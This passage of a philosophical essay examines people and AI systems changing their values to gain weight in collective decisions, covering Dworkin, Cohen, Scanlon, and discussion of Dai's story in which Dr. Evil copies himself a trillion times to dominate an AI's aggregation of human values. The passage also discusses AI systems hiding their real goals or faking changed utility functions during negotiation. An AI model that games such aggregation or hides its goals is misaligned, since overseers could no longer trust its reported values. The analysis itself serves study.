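Philosophers took up a version of this question in a debate about equality. One proposal is that a fair society should make people equal in *welfare*, meaning how satisfied they are or how far they get what they want. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a society that keeps everyone's welfare equal, and where everyone happens to have the same amount of money. One member, Louis, then deliberately cultivates an expensive taste, such as one for plovers' eggs and rare old claret. He is now less satisfied than other people unless he gets more money, so the society has to give him some of theirs to keep welfare equal.

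Suppose ten people have 100 dollars each, and one of them, Louis, now needs 2 dollars for the satisfaction that the others get from 1. To make everyone equally satisfied again, the society must leave Louis with about 182 dollars and the others with about 91 each. Everyone ends up a little less satisfied, including Louis, who accepts this because he thinks life with his new taste is better.

Dworkin thought Louis should not get the money. Louis can keep his old tastes, or he can cultivate the new one and put up with less enjoyment on the same income. It would be unfair to let him have the grander life with no loss of enjoyment when other people would have to pay for it.

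But Dworkin thought Louis's request was unfair because Louis already has his fair share of resources and wants more, not because he cultivated his taste deliberately. Dworkin compared him with Jude, who has always been content with much less money than anyone else. Jude reads Hemingway, sets out to acquire a taste for bullfighting, and asks for enough money to watch it in Spain. Even with the extra money, he would have less than the others. Dworkin thought it would be unfair to refuse him, although he cultivated his taste as deliberately as Louis did. Dworkin concluded that society should aim for equal resources instead of equal welfare.

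G. A. Cohen, also a philosopher, proposed a different test in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989). He thought that people should not be worse off because of bad luck, and that an expensive taste can be bad luck. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul can't help hating fishing, so Cohen would subsidise his photography. But Cohen thought people have no such claim if they could have avoided forming the taste or could now unlearn it. Louis could have avoided forming his, so Cohen would refuse him a subsidy too.

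Cohen later made an exception for some chosen tastes in *Expensive Tastes Ride Again* (2004). He argued that someone who develops a taste because she judges its object worthwhile may still deserve compensation, since she did not choose for it to be expensive. That would not help Carla, whose reason for coming to want all of the café's profit reinvested was to move an average.

On Cohen's original view, any value a person adopts for advantage is suspect because she chose it. Dworkin's view leaves room for someone like Jude. Suppose one member of a village hall has always been so accommodating that the others never take her wishes into account. If she trains herself to mind more, she deliberately gives her wishes more weight, but only as much as everyone else's already have.

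Both philosophers were discussing who should get money, and refusing someone a subsidy is different from ignoring him in a decision. If Louis taught himself to love opera, the town need not buy his tickets, but it would be strange for the town to disregard that love when asking residents whether to build an opera house or a swimming pool. One compromise is to let a new value change what a person's weight supports without adding to the weight. This would stop Mira, who multiplied her utilities by 41 to get a piano, from gaining weight, but it wouldn't work for Carla. Under averaging, her advantage comes from the position she has adopted, so the café can't accept that position without giving her the advantage.

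### Need and strength of desire

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and Urgency*, had already questioned whether wanting something more gives a person a stronger claim to it. He describes a man who wants to build a monument to his god so much that he would give up a decent diet for it. Scanlon argues that the man's claim to other people's help with the monument need not be as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from them. For Scanlon, the strength of a claim depends on its *urgency*, which is how important the interest is by a standard that people with very different preferences could accept.

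Under a rule based on urgency, people can do little to strengthen their claims by changing their own values. The man's monument gets no higher priority however devoted to it he becomes, and he could strengthen his claim only by actually going hungry. Exempting wheelchair access from a village hall's cap on weight applies the same kind of standard.

But nobody urgently needs a piano or a blue wall, and most of a village hall's decisions are like these, so the members would still need another rule for them. They would also have to agree on which interests are urgent, and anyone who wanted more weight would have a reason to argue about the list. For example, the man with the monument would say that honouring his god is the most urgent interest of all.

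### The case for counting every sincere preference

People who think that every sincere preference should count can agree that Carla behaved badly but doubt that this affects how much her present preference should count. She and her cousin both want the café to reinvest everything. Each will be equally frustrated if it doesn't, and neither can switch the desire off. The earlier Carla, who wanted to reinvest 0.9 of the profit, is no longer there to benefit from a rule that serves her wishes. If preferences matter because it is good for people to get what they want, Carla has as strong a claim as her cousin. If she wronged her partners, they can demand an apology or a payment instead of giving her preference less weight. Similarly, a hospital treats a drunk driver's injuries like anyone else's and leaves the punishment to a court.

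Many ordinary values also have dubious origins. People pick up convictions from their parents, from advertisements, or from someone they want to impress. A rule that excluded every value with a dubious origin might have few left to count.

This seems to me the best reply, and it is hard to answer by considering Carla alone. The answer has to consider Anna and Ben, who kept their values and get less of what they want because she changed hers. If the partners count her new value in full, Anna and Ben also have a reason to change theirs before the next decision. The partners could prevent this by announcing in advance that they will discount values adopted for advantage. But if Carla changes anyway, the announcement has failed to deter her, and discounting her new value will frustrate her without undoing the change. The partners would therefore have to bind themselves to the policy beforehand,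 as Schelling's house buyer bound himself with a bet.

### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

One way to discount such values is to aggregate the values people held at an earlier date. Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a science-fiction story about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), prompted a long discussion of cut-off dates. In the story, set in 2045, Dr. Evil is losing a race against the Singularity Institute to build the first intelligent machine. The institute's AI is in its final tests and will start carrying out CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can scan brains and run them as software, but far too slowly to catch up.

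He then realises that he may not need to. CEV is supposed to give every human equal weight, and an *upload*, a human mind copied onto a computer, surely counts as human. If he uploaded himself and made a trillion copies, the rest of humanity would have less than 1 per cent of the weight. But he has storage space for only a few hundred uploads.

His solution is compression. A trillion identical copies of a file take up hardly more space than one, because the computer can store it once and note how often it repeats. Since CEV might treat identical copies as a single person, Dr. Evil gives each one a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies are still almost identical, so all trillion just fit. He then waits for the following week.

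Dr. Evil copies himself without changing his values. Every copy sincerely wants what he has always wanted, so a test that compared his values before and after the scheme would show no change. But his scheme raises the same question as Carla's, because he too changes the inputs to the aggregation rule to get his way. Dai meant the story as evidence against preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. He thought that both this view and CEV give people what they want and weight each individual equally, and that Dr. Evil exploits this combination.

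Some readers suggested counting minds differently. A commenter, Blueberry, proposed that minds with the same utility function should together count for little more than one. Dr. Evil's first copy would add a tenth of his weight, the second a hundredth, and so on, so the total could never exceed 10/9 of his own weight. Blueberry thought that Dr. Evil could get around this only by changing what the copies want, and that the copies would then no longer all support his plans. But small changes might be enough. If one copy loved chess and another loved jazz, their utility functions would differ, and both could still want him to rule.

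Another suggestion was to give more weight to minds that differ from those the AI has already scanned. One critic compared this to an election in which each party gets one vote, however many supporters it has. A second critic pointed out that insane people would gain a lot of weight, while each of the major religions might count as a single person. A third idea was to make weight depend on how a mind is physically implemented. The commenter jimrandomh asked whether people could then gain weight by turning themselves into simpler minds with similar wishes. If so, they might risk their sanity, since it is hard to check that a simpler mind has the same wishes. Dr. Evil's copies would count for less under these rules, but people would have new reasons to change themselves.

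### Choosing a cut-off date

A cut-off date would exclude the copies more simply. Blueberry suggested starting CEV with only people born before a certain year, such as 2005, and letting their extrapolated wishes determine whom to add. The argument for such caution is that the next round can add anyone the first wrongly leaves out, but nobody can remove ten trillion manufactured humans once they are wrongly admitted, because they will outvote everyone else.

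One commenter asked why any particular date would be fair. Using the population of 2000 would favour groups that had many children between 1900 and 2000, while using the population of 1900 would favour groups that grew before then. The commenter saw no obvious reason why Dr. Evil's increase was less legitimate than all the earlier ones. Another commenter, Alexandros, suggested a less arbitrary date, when CEV was first proposed, because nobody could have been trying to manipulate it before then.

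Selecting people by birth date doesn't stop them from changing their values, so someone born in 1985 could still spend decades becoming a fanatic. To prevent this, a rule would have to use everyone's values as they stood on a chosen date, and people who know the date in advance can prepare for it. If Omar's town announces in January that it will average residents' ideals as they stand on 1 July, he has six months to harden his. If it announces in July that it will use the ideals of the previous January, he has no chance to prepare. But before the next decision, residents will expect the town to backdate again, and those who want more weight will keep their values hardened all year. Surprise is therefore more useful for decisions that a group makes only once.

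Counting only the values people held at an early date prevents them from gaining weight by changing their values in anticipation, but it also excludes later, sincere changes of mind. In Gallup polls, 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent did in 2021. A rule that used the values of 1958 would ignore this change, and people born later would have no values to count.

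Extrapolation might recover some of what an early date leaves out. The rule could start with people's values in 1958 and work out what they would have wanted after learning and reflection. If attitudes to marriage changed because of better information and clearer thinking, extrapolation should produce the same change. It might not reproduce a change that came from growing up with classmates of another race, unless it also simulated that experience.

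Another option, suggested by Blueberry's two-stage procedure, is to let people's earlier values determine whether their later ones count. Carla's original self can't be the judge, because she planned the change and would approve it. Her partners could judge instead, but Anna, who wants little reinvestment, would have a reason to reject Carla's new view even if Carla had reached it honestly.

### Excluding deliberate changes

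A rule could consider people's motives instead of the date. Another participant in the discussion of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Gunnar_Zarncke, argued that Dr. Evil's gain differs from earlier population growth because it was deliberate, a distinction societies make in many other cases. Jiro objected that groups have also deliberately reduced other groups' numbers, often by mass murder. Rome destroyed Carthage, for example, yet nobody proposes adding a couple of million Carthaginians to the calculation to compensate. Jiro asked why CEV could accept a population reduced by murder but not one increased by uploading.

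Gunnar_Zarncke replied that the Romans were not trying to gain weight in CEV, and that societies eventually stop holding people to account for what their ancestors did. This narrows the exclusion to changes people make in order to influence the result. That exclusion would miss unintended changes, which can distort the result just as much. Another commenter imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and copies himself into trillions of branches, each testing one hypothesis, and plans to merge or discard them when he has the answer. If the AI reads people's values while the copies exist, he outweighs humanity as completely as Dr. Evil would.

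People often have several motives at once. Suppose Omar reads a convincing study about parks and health, joins the parks movement partly for the company, and also wants to pull the average up. By the end of the year, his ideal has risen from 30 per cent to 80. A fair rule might count the ideal he would have reached if he had believed that nobody would ever use his values to set the budget. If that ideal is 45, then 15 points of the change are sincere and 35 are strategic. But nobody can observe what he would have wanted, so the town has to estimate it. If its estimate is 35, it ignores 10 points of honest persuasion, and if it is 60, it rewards 15 points of strategy.

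Omar may not know the answer himself. Like the debaters Schwardmann and colleagues studied, he may come to believe what suits his side. If he reads only what the parks movement recommends, he can honestly say that the evidence convinced him. A rule that excludes strategic changes would give him a reason to acquire his new values this way.

Designers also have to build the exclusion in before they combine anyone's values, because the people it is meant to exclude could otherwise have enough weight to reject it. In the discussion, the writer Scott Alexander at first suggested that the AI could commit to deleting the clones of anyone who tried Dr. Evil's trick. He thought this would deter people and so increase total utility. Dai asked whose utility he meant, since by then Dr. Evil would have 99 per cent of the weight. Alexander agreed that the AI might make such a commitment against later imitators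 but would not apply it to Dr. Evil.

### Reconstructing what someone used to want

Anyone applying a rule that uses Carla's values from last January has to know what they were, and if nobody scanned her then, must infer them from her history. In the 2025 discussion that produced the cake example, Dai proposed something similar for AI systems that want to merge. He thought that to discourage strategic changes, the systems would have to find out each other's real utility functions, perhaps from records of how each was trained, rather than rely on reported utility functions or even correct observations of current ones. He expected a superintelligent AI to make a good guess from its knowledge of history and its own simulations.

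Ngo was doubtful. He argued that it is generally hard to predict the goals of an agent as intelligent as oneself, because as more intelligence goes into detecting deception, more also goes into deceiving. One could look at how the other AI behaved when it was less capable, but as with humans, it would be hard to tell whether its goals had sincerely changed or it had just become better at hiding bad ones.

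Another participant suggested that AI systems might develop a way to verifiably reveal their internal workings whenever the other side offered to do the same. He compared this to the Cold War, when he said the United States and the Soviet Union each knowingly left some of the other's spies in place. During a false alarm, the spies could report that no attack was under way.

A developer that keeps dated copies of a neural network could offer very good evidence of this kind, since the other side could test how the system behaved before any change. The copies would not show why the developer changed it. They would also need protection against forgery, and a party that had lost its early copies might be unfairly suspected.

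The evidence about people is much patchier. A historian might learn something about Carla's earlier wishes from her letters, her purchases and the minutes of partners' meetings. But if she expects someone to read these, she can plant evidence years in advance, for instance by keeping a diary that praises reinvestment. Records are more reliable if they date from before anyone had a reason to falsify them, which is also why Alexandros's cut-off date was attractive.

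Mira's choices stayed the same when she multiplied her utilities, so even a complete and honest record of her behaviour would not reveal the change. An investigator would need evidence of how strongly she felt beforehand, such as an old brain scan.

### Children raised to be useful

Reconstructing a person's original values also assumes that they had some. Suppose Omar keeps his own values but raises his daughter Ada to care about parks above everything else, because he expects the town to go on averaging ideals for decades. Ada grows up loving parks, knows nothing of the plan, and would be hurt to learn of it. She has never changed her mind, so looking into her past would not turn up more moderate values.

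On Cohen's 1989 view, Ada's wish counts because she could not have helped acquiring it. Ignoring it would penalise her for something her father, Omar, did. But if the town counts her wish, Omar gets what he planned for, and other parents have a reason to copy him. The town could reduce Omar's weight instead, though he may have died by the time Ada is old enough for her wishes to be counted. It would also have to distinguish him from parents who teach their children to love parks because they love parks themselves. Almost all parents pass on some values on purpose, and most would be pleased if those values prevailed.

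A developer could similarly train an AI from the beginning to be uncompromising in negotiations. Dai's proposal would not catch this, because the training records would show that the system had never had a different utility function. Anyone who wanted to discount that function would have to consider the developer's aims as well as the system's.

### Equal shares

Dworkin's answer was to stop basing people's shares on their values. In the second part of *What Is Equality?*, he imagines shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on it. The auction ends when nobody would prefer another person's purchases to their own. Louis can still cultivate a taste for plovers' eggs, but he must pay for them with his own clamshells.

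This removes most of the reward for self-modification. If Ann and Bob each own half of the cake, Ann gains nothing by coming to insist on 0.6 of it, because Bob can walk away and eat his half. If Carla makes herself keener on reinvestment but can invest only her own third of the profit, she is worse off by her original values, because she spends money she would have preferred to keep. In a small auction, a bidder might still gain a little by coming to want something less, because each person's bids affect the prices. This effect shrinks as the number of bidders grows.

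Equal clamshells would be unfair to someone like Joan, who needs a wheelchair and would have less left for everything else after buying one. Dworkin would ask how much insurance an average person would buy against a disability if everyone faced the same risk of having one. Society would then tax people as if they had bought this insurance, and pay Joan accordingly. She can't increase the payment by wanting it more, because it depends on what the average person would have chosen.

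A rule of equal shares still has to specify who gets a share. If each of Dr. Evil's copies received a full one, he would own nearly everything. The AI could require copies to divide their original's share, so he would gain nothing by copying himself. Gunnar_Zarncke made a similar point about children by comparing CEV to a will. He suggested that under an ordinary inheritance, children born after the testator's death would have to live off their parent's portion, whereas a family trust might benefit every descendant equally. Dividing a parent's share would stop people from having children to gain weight in the aggregation, but a child with four siblings would start life with a fifth of what an only child gets.

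People also can't divide everything they have to decide about. The trustees can put the library at the mill, in the square or in the park, but they can't split it among themselves and each choose a site. If Bob spends his share on a trumpeter who plays under Ann's window, he and Ann need a rule about noise, and Ann can try to influence that rule by becoming more sensitive to noise.

Equal shares may also leave a group without things that all its members want. Suppose each of the 21 members of the village hall has 100 dollars, and a piano that costs 600 dollars would be worth 40 dollars to each of them. Together they value it at 840 dollars, but nobody would buy it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. They could agree to contribute about 29 dollars each, but then they would have to decide together whether to buy the piano. A member who came to dislike music could ask to be excused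 from paying, and the others would have to decide whether to believe her and whether it mattered why she had changed.
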